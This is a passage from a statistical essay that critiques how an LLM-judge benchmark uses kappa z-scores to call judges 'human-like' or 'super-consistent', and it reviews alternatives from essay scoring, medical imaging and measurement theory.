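With a cutoff of 1.5, no judge counts as super-consistent, because the highest z-score is 1.45. A human annotator wouldn't always fall within a cutoff of 1, so narrowly missing it doesn't prove that a judge is unlike people.

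The correlation test has no effect on the final list. All 18 models that failed it have z-scores of −2.38 or lower, so they would also have failed the second step. Han and colleagues also treat a kappa below 0.61 as a sign that a judge departs significantly from human patterns. Only four models fall below that level, and their z-scores are all below −7.

More surprisingly, a stricter correlation cutoff of 0.825 in the first step would have given practically the same list of passing judges without the second step's kappas and z-scores. At least 26 of the 27 passing judges have a correlation of 0.826 or more, and no failing judge exceeds 0.823. The results contain no clear case of a harsh judge with a high correlation and a low kappa. Kappa might make more of a difference on a task with no reference answer, where judges are freer to be harsh or lenient.

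### The human mean doesn't fit the z-scores

If the human mean is 0.801, a judge with a lower kappa must have a negative z-score. But six judges in the results have a kappa below 0.801 and a positive z-score. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798 and a z-score of +0.61.

Qwen3 30B has a kappa of 0.780 and a z-score of −0.04, while Qwen2.5 72B has a kappa of 0.785 and a z-score of +0.14. Linear interpolation between them gives a z-score of zero at a kappa of about 0.781. The z-scores therefore seem to use a human mean about 0.02 lower than the one in the text.

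The dynamic version can't explain this. Let H be the mean kappa between people and J the judge's mean kappa with them. If each person's average includes two other people and the judge, the mean of those averages is

M = (2H + J) / 3

and the judge's distance from it is

J − M = 2(J − H) / 3

The difference J − M always has the same sign as J − H. With H at 0.801 and J at 0.798, the mean M is 0.800, so the judge is still below it. For Qwen3 30B, M would be 0.794, putting the judge 0.014 below the mean. A z-score of −0.04 would then require a standard deviation of 0.35, which is far too large to be plausible for annotators who agree this well.

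Averaging all six pairs in the group gives M = (H + J)/2, which has the same problem. Any weighted average of H and J lies between them, so a judge below the human mean is also below the average.

A second mismatch is in the kappas of the passing judges. The text gives a range of 0.781 to 0.816, but in the results the kappas run from 0.753 to 0.813, and more than half are below 0.781. Some of these numbers may come from an earlier round of analysis, though that is a guess.

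The gap matters because the standard deviations are small. If the human mean is 0.781, dividing each passing judge's distance from that mean by the judge's z-score gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 to 0.03. An error of 0.02 in the mean can therefore change a judge's z-score by up to 1.

Suppose the human mean really is 0.801 and the standard deviation is 0.03. Mixtral 8x22B's z-score falls from 1.45 to 0.4, and none of the four super-consistent judges keeps that label. At least 11 of the 23 human-like judges fall below −1 and fail. Llama 3.1 70B and Bagel 34B, both 0.003 from the human mean, are now closer to it than the previous closest judge, Qwen3 30B, which Han and colleagues single out as remarkably close to human performance.

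If 0.781 is right instead, the published labels can stay as they are, but the text understates the super-consistent judges' lead over people, which would be 0.023 to 0.032 rather than 0.003 to 0.012. Both are small differences in kappa.

### Equal kappas, different z-scores

In the results, judges with the same kappa often have different z-scores, which couldn't happen if the mean and standard deviation were fixed. For example, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly equal kappas, 0.728 and 0.730, but z-scores of −1.55 and −2.73. If the human mean is 0.781 for both, the standard deviation is about 0.034 for GPT-4o and 0.019 for Llama.

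This changes the outcome at both cutoffs. At the lower one, Mixtral 8x7B fails with a kappa of 0.754, while Qwen2.5 32B passes with 0.753. At the upper one, Bagel 34B is super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 is human-like with 0.806.

The dynamic version could produce such reversals in the way shown above if some judges agree more unevenly with the three annotators than others do. GPT-4o would then have a better z-score than Llama 3.1 8B partly because its agreement leaned more toward one annotator. Readers can't check this without the three kappas behind each judge's average, and the results give only the average.

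Another possible cause is missing scores. An LLM sometimes returns no usable rating, and if researchers drop those items, they have to recalculate the human kappas on the remaining ones. Each judge would then be compared with a slightly different baseline. *Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge*, from the graph machine learning library PyTorch Geometric, shows how this can happen. The code adapts a scoring system by Gilberto Titericz, who co-wrote Judge's Verdict. It retries a failed rating up to 200 times for the first prompt and 20 for the second, but it can still end up without a score, and its guidance is to skip such items.

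The study's own code may handle failures differently. Missing scores also seem unlikely to explain the 0.02 gap in the human mean, since they would have to shift the baseline by a similar amount for many models.

### Five possible scores against three

Cohen's kappa counts two scores as agreeing only if they are the same. The paper doesn't describe how the judge's five possible scores were matched to the annotators' three. A judge's 0.75 could have been converted to 1 or 0.5, or counted as a disagreement with every annotator.

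The choice can matter a lot. Here are invented scores for 100 answers from one person and one judge:

| | Judge: 0 | Judge: 0.25 | Judge: 0.5 | Judge: 0.75 | Judge: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: 0 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person: 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Person: 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 40 |

The same scores give three quite different kappas:

| Treatment of 0.25 and 0.75 | Raw agreement | Kappa |
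|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearer end (0 or 1) | 87% | 0.785 |
| Move to the middle (0.5) | 84% | 0.756 |
| Leave as they are | 74% | 0.630 |

In the study's results, a judge with a kappa of 0.785 is slightly above the human average, one with 0.756 only just passes, and one with 0.630 fails by a wide margin. The best rule for reassigning scores of 0.25 and 0.75 also depends on the judge, because a judge that often gives different ratings to the two prompts will have more of these scores.

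Judges that ignore the instructions make the problem worse. PyTorch Geometric's version accepts ratings of 1 and 3 even though the prompts allow only 0, 2 and 4, which raises the number of possible averages from five to nine. It also looks for the digit 4 first, anywhere in the reply, so it records "2 out of 4" as a 4. Whether or not the study used the same rules, a judge's kappa depends partly on the software that parses its replies.

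### Three annotators or a larger pool?

The paper also doesn't say whether the same three people labelled all 1,994 items. "Three annotators per sample" could mean a fixed panel of three or a larger pool from which three people scored each item.

With a fixed panel, the kappas AB, AC and BC each measure agreement between two people. With a pool, A, B and C may be spreadsheet columns that each contain labels from many people. If one annotator is unusually lenient but their labels are spread evenly over the three columns, all three become slightly more lenient and the difference between that person and the others disappears. The standard deviation would then understate the differences between people, and z-scores would be too far from zero in both directions. Some judges would fail, and others would be called super-consistent, only because each column mixed different annotators' labels.

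Han and colleagues have published only one version of the paper, and it leaves these questions open. They describe a public release with scripts for evaluating judges and 600 human annotations, three for each of 200 items, which is about a tenth of the full set of 1,994. Others could use the release to check the method on those 200 items, but not to recalculate a human mean based on the full set. The two values for the human mean might come from different sets of items, since a difference of 0.02 between a small sample and the full set would not be unusual.

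### What "human-like" means here

Han and colleagues describe human-like judges as preserving the nuances and natural variation of human judgment. A z-score near zero can't show that a judge does this, because it contains no information about which answers the judge gets wrong.

A judge that accepts every answer with the right number but the wrong unit could make as many errors as a person who occasionally misreads an answer. The two could then have the same kappa with the annotators, and both could count as human-like. The person's errors may largely cancel out over many answers, but the judge's would all favour systems that confuse units, so a developer using the judge to compare two systems could pick the wrong one.

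For the same reason, the comparison with a Turing test overstates what passing this benchmark shows. Someone trying to find the machine among four raters would look at the individual labels, and might quickly notice that one rater never objects to a wrong unit. A judge passes this benchmark if its average agreement is ordinary, even when its pattern of errors would identify it as the machine.

Han and colleagues suggest human-like judges for content moderation, creative work and ethical assessment, where different opinions can be legitimate, and super-consistent ones for standardised testing and compliance checks. They acknowledge that the benchmark can't determine whether super-consistency is a strength or a weakness. The advice about human-like judges also needs caution, because every item in the study had a reference answer and none tested how a judge handles questions that reasonable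 people disagree on.

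## What a z-score from a few annotators can show

Han and colleagues call a judge human-like if its z-score lies between −1 and 1. The label makes sense only if people would usually score in that range. One way to check is to calculate what z-score an exchangeable annotator would get, meaning another person drawn from the same population as the panel.

### How a fourth person would score

The answer below is an original calculation, not a result from Han and colleagues or other published work. It assumes that some people agree with everyone a little more than others do:

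kappa between i and j = mu + a_i + a_j

Here mu is the average agreement in the population. The effect a_i is positive if person i agrees with others more than most people do, and negative if less. The effects are normally distributed with mean 0. The model leaves out sampling error, as if everyone had labelled an unlimited number of items.

If m annotators have effects that average ā, the mean human kappa is mu + 2ā, because each human pair contains two annotators. A newcomer J's average kappa with the annotators is mu + a_J + ā. Subtracting the human mean from J's average leaves a_J − ā.

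The z-score divides this difference by the standard deviation of the human kappas. Han and colleagues' formula takes that deviation over all human pairs and divides the sum of squares by the number of pairs (the "population" version). Under the model, this gives

SD = S × √(2(m − 2)/m)

where S is the sample standard deviation of the annotators' effects, with m − 1 as the divisor. The newcomer's difference divided by S × √((m + 1)/m) follows a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. A t distribution looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, because S is itself an estimate from a few people and is sometimes far too small. Combining the two expressions gives

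z = t × √((m + 1) / (2(m − 2)))

With three annotators, z is √2 times a t variable with two degrees of freedom. The table shows how ordinary newcomers would score:

| Annotators | Multiplier of t | Newcomers within ±1 | Newcomers beyond ±3 | Cutoff that 5% of newcomers exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.41 | 45% | 17% | ±6.1 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 56% | 7% | ±3.6 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 63% | 4% | ±2.8 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 74% | 0.6% | ±1.9 |
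| Very many | 0.71 | 84% | Almost none | ±1.4 |

So with a panel of three, an ordinary fourth person would count as human-like less than half the time. They would fail 28% of the time and count as super-consistent another 28%.

With three annotators, the 5% significance threshold for a z-score is 6.1. Han and colleagues describe their cutoff of 1 as stricter than the conventional threshold of 1.96, but that threshold assumes a normal distribution, and about 30% of ordinary fourth annotators would have z-scores further than 1.96 from zero. Only seven of the 54 judges in the benchmark have z-scores at least 6.1 from zero, and all seven had already failed the correlation test.

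Adding annotators makes extreme scores rarer, but the share of scores within ±1 approaches 84%, not the 68% expected from a normal distribution. This is because each human kappa varies with two people's effects, while the newcomer's average varies mainly with one. The standard deviation over pairs is therefore too large a yardstick for a big panel, and it is too unreliable for a panel of three.

The percentages are only approximate for real panels. Kappa can't exceed 1, so agreement among excellent annotators won't follow a normal distribution. Two annotators may also share an interpretation of the guidelines and so agree with each other more than their separate effects predict.

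### Pairs that share a person

Five annotators form ten pairs, but the ten kappas are not independent, because each annotator appears in four pairs. If annotator A was careless, the kappas for AB, AC, AD and AE are all low for the same reason. In the model, the kappas of two pairs that share an annotator correlate at 0.5. All ten kappas come from five annotator effects, so the t distribution for five annotators has four degrees of freedom rather than the nine that ten independent kappas would give.

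Treating the pairwise kappas as independent also overstates how precisely the human mean is known. With five annotators, who form ten pairs, the true standard error of the mean is twice what it would be for ten independent kappas. With ten annotators, who form 45 pairs, it is three times what it would be for 45 independent kappas.

If the judge misreads the rubric, its kappas with all the annotators fall together. Comparing the judge with more annotators gives a better estimate of its average agreement with people, but the effect of the misreading doesn't average out.

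### Which standard deviation?

Two studies can calculate quite different z-scores from identical labels. Take again the human kappas of 0.82 (AB), 0.80 (AC) and 0.78 (BC), and a judge with an average of 0.73. The spread can be the standard deviation of these three kappas. It can also be the standard deviation of each person's average agreement with the other two, which is 0.81 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.79 for C. In either case, the researcher can divide the sum of squares by three or by two:

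| Spread calculated over | Divide by three | Divide by two |
|---|---|---|
| The three pairs | SD 0.016, z = −4.3 | SD 0.020, z = −3.5 |
| The three people's averages | SD 0.008, z = −8.6 | SD 0.010, z = −7.0 |

With three annotators, the standard deviation of the annotators' averages is always half that of the pair scores. A's average leaves out only the pair BC, so if BC is 0.02 below the mean, A's average is 0.01 above it. Using annotators' averages instead of pair scores therefore doubles every z-score. If a study used annotators' averages, calculated the standard deviation with a divisor of three, and kept the cutoff at 1, only 24% of ordinary fourth annotators would pass.

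The choice matters less with larger panels. Switching to people's averages multiplies z by 1.6 with five annotators and still by 1.4 with a very large panel. A reader can't interpret a published z-score without knowing which of these calculations produced it.

### Testing one case against a few controls

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* that researchers often used to calculate the patient's z-score and look it up in a normal table. This flags too many healthy people as impaired, because the standard deviation of a small sample is often too low and dividing by it inflates the score.

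The standard remedy is a t-test that Crawford and Howell popularised in neuropsychology in 1998:

t = (patient's score − control mean) / (s × √((n + 1)/n))

The n controls have a standard deviation of s, and the test uses n − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor (n + 1)/n allows for error in the control mean, and the t distribution allows for error in s.

A one-sample t-test treats the patient's score as a fixed number. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* describes Crawford and Howell's test as more conservative because it assumes that the patient's score varies as much as a control's. With three controls, the one-sample t-value is exactly twice Crawford and Howell's for the same data. When the score belongs to an automated judge, the one-sample test checks whether the judge agrees with people less than the average person does, while Crawford and Howell's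 test checks whether the judge's level of agreement would be unusual for a person, which is closer to what "human-like" suggests.

Under the additive model, a z-score over pairs converts directly into their test:

t = z × √(2(m − 2) / (m + 1))

With three annotators, the t-value is z divided by 1.41. A judge with a z-score of −2 therefore has a t-value of −1.41 and a one-sided p-value of 0.15. Rittmo and McIntosh point out that this p-value also estimates the share of the population that would score lower than the individual being tested. About 15% of ordinary annotators would therefore agree with the panel less than this judge does, compared with 2% under a normal distribution.

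Even the 15% is extremely uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated with a method Rittmo and McIntosh describe, runs from 0.03% to 60%. With only three annotators, we can't tell whether the judge is worse than nearly everyone or slightly better than the typical person.

The test needs independent scores from the controls, but pairwise kappas aren't independent. The annotators' averages aren't either, since A's and B's averages both include the kappa between A and B. The conversion avoids this problem only if the additive model is roughly right.

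A larger panel also can't make every weak judge stand out. Rittmo and McIntosh note that more controls give a better estimate of how much people vary, but adding controls doesn't reduce the variation itself. About 16% of people will still agree with others less than a judge one standard deviation below the human average does, however many annotators are added.

Rittmo and McIntosh keep the z-score as an effect size that describes how many of the controls' standard deviations separate the case from the controls' mean. This use is reasonable for judges too, as long as nobody reads the number as a probability.

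### How one annotator can change the result

The choice of annotators can change the measured agreement. *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (Gwet, 2008) lists every rating from a study in which nine psychologists sorted 40 computer-modified images of adolescents into five stages of physical development. The kappa for the whole panel is 0.62. It rises to 0.69 without psychologist 9 and falls to 0.60 without psychologist 8.

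The ratings make it possible to treat some of the psychologists as judges. Psychologist 8 agrees with the other eight more than anyone else does, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Psychologist 6 has an average of 0.58, lower than everyone except psychologist 9. The table compares both with two panels of three that differ in a single member:

| Panel | Kappas within the panel | Mean | SD | Psychologist 6 | Psychologist 8 |
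|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 5 | 0.687, 0.685, 0.655 | 0.676 | 0.014 | kappa 0.568, z = −7.5 | kappa 0.748, z = +5.0 |
| 2, 4 and 9 | 0.687, 0.434, 0.310 | 0.477 | 0.157 | kappa 0.497, z = +0.1 | kappa 0.632, z = +1.0 |

When psychologist 9 replaces psychologist 5, psychologist 6 goes from looking like an outlier to looking almost exactly average. Psychologist 8's lead over the panel rises from 0.07 to 0.15, yet the z-score falls from 5.0 to just under 1. These panels are deliberately extreme examples, but a reader couldn't tell from a published z-score that it came from such a panel.

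With the first panel, a judge needs an average kappa between 0.66 and 0.69 to count as human-like, so a trivial gap is enough to fail. With the second, any average from 0.32 to 0.63 qualifies. Poor judges can pass there because one annotator disagrees with the others, which lowers the human mean and widens the spread.

The z-score works better with a larger panel. Psychologist 9 gives the same label as each of the other eight 52% of the time on average, while pairs among those eight agree 75% of the time. The z-score for raw agreement, instead of kappa, is −3.9. With eight annotators, this converts to a t-value of −4.5 and a two-sided p-value of 0.003. Multiplying the p-value by nine, to correct for Psychologist 9 being the most extreme of the nine, still leaves it below 0.03.

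### Annotator spread and sampling error

The kappas in the first panel are probably so close by luck. With only 40 images, each one is a rough estimate. A simple formula for the standard error of kappa, which treats the chance agreement Pe as known, is

SE = √(Po × (1 − Po) / N) / (1 − Pe)

where N is the number of items. For psychologists 2 and 4, who agree on 75% of images, this gives about 0.09. The standard deviation of 0.014 within their panel is far smaller than that, so the same three people could easily have produced a much wider spread on another 40 images.

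Human kappas differ because of annotator spread and sampling error. Annotator spread is real variation in how well people agree with others, and it would remain however many items they labelled. Sampling error arises because they labelled only a sample of the possible items, and it shrinks as the sample grows. With an observed agreement of 0.90 and a chance agreement of 0.50, kappa is 0.80 and its standard error is 0.06 for 100 items or 0.013 for 2,000. The standard deviation used in a z-score combines annotator spread and sampling error in unknown proportions.

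Gwet estimated how much the choice of images and the choice of psychologists each contributed to the standard error of the psychologists' overall kappa. The images contributed 4.5 percentage points and the psychologists 5.5, for a combined standard error of about 7. The 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 71% if it allows only for the choice of images, but from 48% to 77% if it allows for both, so it no longer excludes a kappa of 50%.

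Many published confidence intervals account only for the choice of items. They describe how well these particular annotators agree, but readers tend to apply them to people in general. Gwet tested the effect of ignoring the choice of raters by simulation, drawing samples from an invented population of 20 raters and 100 subjects whose true kappa was known. With five raters, 95% intervals that ignored the choice of raters contained the true kappa 91% of the time with 20 subjects and 87% with 50.

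Adding subjects made these intervals worse because it narrowed them without reducing the error from having only five raters. Intervals that allowed for error from both subjects and raters contained the true value 94% and 91% of the time. With seven or more raters, they contained it 93% to 96% of the time.

### When annotators rotate

If annotators from a pool rotate freely among three columns of labels, their personal effects largely average out, so the kappas between pairs of columns differ mostly because of sampling error.

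This changes what happens when the dataset grows. Suppose a judge's kappa is always 0.04 below the human mean and the agreement rates are the same as above. In the table, the fixed panel has a true spread of 0.03 between annotators, and the rotating panel has no true spread between columns. The figures are approximate because they are calculated as if the sampling errors of different pairs were independent.

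| Items | Sampling error of one kappa | z with a fixed panel | z with rotating annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | −1.3 | −6.7 |

The z-score settles near −1.3 with a fixed panel, but with rotating annotators its magnitude keeps growing with the square root of the number of items, even though the judge hasn't changed. A researcher could then make almost any judge look unlike people by labelling enough data, because the z-score measures whether the gap exceeds sampling error and no longer compares the judge with individual people.

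This could affect Han and colleagues' benchmark if its annotators rotated. Its z-scores imply standard deviations of about 0.02 to 0.03, not far above the 0.013 that sampling error alone would give each kappa at that number of items.

*EUDAIMONIA* has a similar difficulty, though its design is different. Its six annotators formed three separate pairs, and each pair labelled its own 30 responses. By the formula above, the kappa for one pair has a standard error of about 0.12, so sampling error could explain most of any spread between the pairs. *EUDAIMONIA* sensibly reports pooled figures and doesn't calculate a z-score. The pooled human kappa is 0.76, and the judge's kappa with the annotators is 0.71. Even after pooling, the human kappa has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the gap of 0.05.

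Researchers can still estimate annotator spread when annotators rotate if they record who gave each label. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark give guidelines for choosing reliability coefficients for numerical ratings when the raters partly vary from one subject to the next. They use generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores into parts due to subjects, raters and other sources. They also say that researchers often misunderstand the distinction between fixed raters, who are the only people of interest, and random raters, who represent a larger population. A z-score meant to compare a judge with humans in general needs to treat the annotators as random raters.

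The problem also arises outside LLM judging. Gwet (2018) complains in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design* that researchers often analyse agreement without accounting for the study's design, which can make the resulting coefficients misleading.

### Small z-scores and different tasks

A z-score near zero can come from a small gap or from a large standard deviation. Only a small gap is evidence that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. Psychologist 6 had a z-score of +0.1 with the second panel. The gap was small, but the standard deviation was so large that a kappa 0.15 lower would also have passed.

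Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove there is none. To support a claim of equivalence, as in a formal equivalence test, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and then show that the true gap is very probably smaller. A z-score involves no such limit, and its cutoff, measured in kappa, depends on how much the annotators happened to differ.

For the same reason, z-scores from different tasks aren't comparable. The six human pairs in *NormasTCU* had weighted kappas from 0.55 to 0.73. The standard deviation of the six must be between 0.05 and 0.09, whatever the middle four values are, so a judge 0.10 below the human mean would have a z-score between −1.1 and −1.9. With the standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03 implied by Han and colleagues' results, the same gap would give a z-score between −3.3 and −5. The two studies use different versions of kappa, but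 even with the same version, the more negative z-score wouldn't by itself mean that the second judge was worse.

Averaging z-scores over several tasks makes the problem worse. Each gap between the evaluator and the human mean is divided by that task's standard deviation, so the tasks with the smallest spreads dominate the average. The annotators on those tasks may really be interchangeable, or their three kappas may be close by chance.

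### What to report instead

The most useful number is the raw gap, which is the judge's average kappa with the annotators minus the average kappa between annotators. A reader can decide whether a gap of 0.03 matters for a given purpose without knowing how the annotators varied.

A paper could next report the pairwise agreement values. With three annotators, there are only six, three between people and three between the judge and each person. Readers could use them to spot a dissenting annotator or a judge that agrees mainly with one person, and to calculate any version of the z-score. *NormasTCU* prints the full matrix for its four human and six LLM annotators. It also reports each LLM's bias, and the LLMs that overrated relevance the least had the highest kappas with people. A researcher can act on that finding, for instance by adjusting the prompt, whereas a z-score doesn't show why a judge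 disagrees with people.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which tests LLMs on scientific discovery, gives much of this information for its three automated judges. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports each judge's kappa with a confidence interval and the range of kappas between pairs of its five experts:

| Score | Judge's kappa | Range between pairs of experts |
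|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure (quadratic weights) | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

The range shows that the validity judge is level with the lowest human pair, which the summary "within the human range" would omit. But a range can only widen as annotators join the panel, which makes it easier for a judge to fall inside it. The comparison also favours the judges because their kappas measure agreement with the experts' combined labels, while the experts' kappas measure agreement with each other. The judges' kappas with individual experts run from 0.66 to 0.88.

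The gap between the human and judge kappas needs an interval that accounts for variation in both items and annotators. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the gap. Each draw should keep all the labels for an item together and calculate both kappas on the same items. Some items are hard for everyone, and calculating the gap within each draw cancels much of that shared variation.

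Resampling annotators takes more care because a draw can include the same person twice. That person would agree perfectly with their own copy, so the calculation has to leave such pairs out. Three annotators also allow only ten different combinations, and three of these contain one person three times, which leaves no human pair to compare. An interval built from the other seven would look more precise than it is. For panels this small, it is better to give an interval for the items, state that it applies only to these three people, and show how the gap changes when each annotator is left out in turn.

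## Older practice in essay scoring, medical imaging and translation

Testing companies, medical imaging researchers and organisers of translation contests compared programs with people long before LLM judges existed. Unlike Han and colleagues' z-score, none of the measures they settled on divides a gap by the spread among annotators.

### Williams' index

In a 1976 paper in *Biometrics*, the statistician George Williams divided a new rater's average agreement with a panel by the panel's average agreement with itself:

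index = (mean agreement of the newcomer with each annotator) / (mean agreement over all pairs of annotators)

An index of 1 means the newcomer agrees with the annotators as well as they agree with each other. The numerator and denominator both compare one rater with another, so the index avoids the unfair advantage a judge gets when it is compared with a consensus label.

The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed with annotators in 156 of 180 comparisons, and pairs of annotators agreed in 80 of 90, so its index is 0.867/0.889 = 0.975. If every label was a yes or a no, the judge must have agreed with exactly one annotator on each of the 10 responses where the annotators disagreed, which accounts for 10 of its 156 agreements. The other 146 come from 73 responses on which all three raters agreed. On the remaining 7 responses, the judge contradicted both annotators.

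Applied to this breakdown, the usual approximation for the error of a ratio gives a standard error of 0.038 and a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.05. The judge could plausibly be anywhere from 10% below the human level to 5% above it. The interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of annotators.

The index needs no estimate of spread, so it can't explode when three human kappas happen to be close together. The psychologists in Gwet's data, with kappa as the measure of agreement, show the difference:

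| Panel | Newcomer | Kappa with panel | Kappa within panel | Williams' index | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 5 | Psychologist 6 | 0.568 | 0.676 | 0.84 | −7.5 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | Psychologist 8 | 0.748 | 0.676 | 1.11 | +5.0 |
| 2, 4 and 9 | Psychologist 6 | 0.497 | 0.477 | 1.04 | +0.1 |
| 2, 4 and 9 | Psychologist 8 | 0.632 | 0.477 | 1.32 | +1.0 |

An index of 0.84 is easier to interpret than a z-score of −7.5, but it doesn't show whether 0.84 would be unusual for a person. Psychologist 9, compared with psychologists 2 and 4, would get only 0.54. The index also depends on who is on the panel, because one dissenting annotator lowers the denominator and raises the index for every new evaluator.

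Researchers have to state which measure of agreement they used to calculate the index, because the choice changes the result. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of items and people agree with each other on 90%, the index is 0.89. With chance agreement of 50%, the corresponding kappas are 0.60 and 0.80, and the index is 0.75. Williams used raw agreement, which never gets close to zero in practice. Kappa can, and the ratio then becomes useless. For example, if people have a kappa of 0.08 with each other, a judge with a kappa of 0.12 gets an index of 1.5.

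### Computer-drawn outlines

Chalana and Kim brought the index to medical imaging in 1997. They wanted to know whether a program's outlines of organs in ultrasound images differed from experts' outlines as much as the experts' differed from each other. One set of 44 images showed hearts, and another showed fetal heads and abdomens.

Two outlines never match exactly, so Chalana and Kim measured the distance between them, either as an average along the outline or as the largest gap. They then used the reciprocal of distance in place of agreement:

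index = (mean of 1/distance from the program to each expert) / (mean of 1/distance over all pairs of experts)

They calculated a confidence interval by leaving out one image at a time, and accepted the program if the interval's upper end was above 1. This rule is lenient with small datasets because they tend to produce wide intervals, which often extend above 1 even if the program is clearly worse than the experts.

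Reciprocals have their own drawback, because two experts whose outlines nearly coincide can dominate the denominator. Suppose the distances between three experts' outlines are 1, 3 and 3 millimetres, and the program's outline is 2 millimetres from each of them. The program is closer to the experts on average than they are to each other (2 millimetres against 2.33), yet its index is only 0.90.

Chalana and Kim tried a second test, which measured the share of images on which the program's outline was no further from any expert's outline than the two most distant experts' outlines were from each other. With four experts, they expected an expert-like program to meet this condition on 80% of images. The program fell short in three comparisons that it had passed on Williams' index, so they concluded that the second test was very stringent.

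Alberola-López, Martin-Fernandez and Ruiz-Alzola (2004) showed in their *Comments on* Chalana and Kim's paper that the 80% was a mistake. Four experts and a program produce five outlines of each image, and one pair of these is the furthest apart. If the program is exchangeable with the experts, its outline belongs to that pair two times in five, so it falls within the experts' range on only 60% of images. With n experts, the expected share is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

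With 60% as the target, the two tests gave the same verdict in all nine comparisons, but the passes are weak evidence. The program's measurement of fetal head width was within range on 48.5% of images, which counts as compatible with 60% only because there were so few images. For the 44 heart images, a one-sided test at the 5% level would accept any share above about 48%.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge that gives numerical scores. An ordinary additional annotator would be expected to score between the lowest and highest human scores on 50% of items with a panel of three, and on 82% with a panel of ten. A judge that stays within the range of three people on 55% of items has therefore done slightly better than expected of a person. On coarse scales, ties raise the expected percentages.

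### Three limits from essay scoring

Testing companies have used programs to score essays since the 1990s, usually alongside people. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) set out guidelines that much of the field still follows. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a study from the testing organisation ETS, give the limits as follows:

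| Check | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa, or correlation, between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Drop from the human–human kappa to the machine–human kappa | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardised difference between the mean machine score and the mean human score | Less than 0.15 |

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the machine scores account for about half the variance in human scores. Williamson and colleagues wrote the guidelines for machine scores that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. They did not intend meeting the guidelines to be enough, without other evidence, to prove that a program could replace human scorers.

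The first limit doesn't depend on how well people agree. If two annotators reach only 0.68 with each other, a program that agrees with them equally well still fails. The second limit caps the raw gap from the human baseline. Unlike a z-score cutoff, it doesn't tighten when a few annotators happen to agree equally well with each other.

Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4o, GPT-5 chat and Llama 3.1 8B all failed Han and colleagues' benchmark on their z-scores, but would meet the essay-scoring limits on kappa and on the drop from human agreement. Their kappas ran from 0.72 to 0.75, against a human mean of 0.80 or perhaps 0.78. The comparison is rough because those kappas are unweighted, but it shows how much stricter the z-score cutoff was on that panel.

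### Catching a harsh judge

The third limit concerns severity:

standardised mean difference = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the human scores across essays

Some studies divide by a standard deviation that combines the human and machine scores. In either case, the denominator measures how much scores vary across essays, not how much annotators disagree.

Suppose the human scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0 across essays, and the machine's scores average 2.8. The standardised mean difference is −0.20, which is over the limit. If the annotators' own averages are 2.95, 3.00 and 3.05, their standard deviation is 0.05, and the machine is four of these standard deviations below the human mean. If their averages are 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4, it is only half a standard deviation below. The standardised mean difference is −0.20 in both cases, because the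 machine would lower students' scores by the same amount on average.

The harsh judge from the earlier five-answer example passes the first limit, with a weighted kappa of 0.80, but its standardised mean difference is −0.71, nearly five times the third limit. Casabianca and colleagues found something similar on a real test question, where the weighted kappa was 0.78 after they shifted the machine scores by 0.57 standard deviations of the true scores.

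An average of zero can hide errors that cancel, such as leniency toward weak essays and harshness toward strong ones. It can also hide unequal treatment of different groups of students. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) therefore recommends also calculating the difference for each group, with a limit of 0.10 or 0.15. It recommends a confidence interval too, because some groups are small. The denominator remains the standard deviation for the whole sample so the results are comparable.

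*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which ChatGPT scored essays lower than people did on a scale from 1 to 6. The gap was 1.1 points for Asian American students and 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students. Correcting only the overall average would leave the 0.2-point difference between groups in place.

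### PRMSE

All the measures so far treat human scores as the target, even though those scores contain errors. Proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE, estimates how well the machine predicts the true score, in the sense of classical test theory:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the machine against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A value of 0 means the predictions are no better than giving every answer the average score, and a negative value means they are worse.

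Nobody can observe true scores, but two independent ratings of the same answers are enough to estimate both parts of the fraction. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the variance of one annotator's errors. Subtracting that variance from the variance of the human ratings gives an estimate of the variance of the true scores, and subtracting it from the machine's mean squared difference from a human rating gives an estimate of the machine's mean squared error against the true scores.

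The table applies this to one machine and two invented groups of annotators:

| Quantity | Noisy annotators | Careful annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Variance of one annotator's errors | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Correlation between two annotators | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Machine's mean squared difference from a rating | 0.52 | 0.22 |
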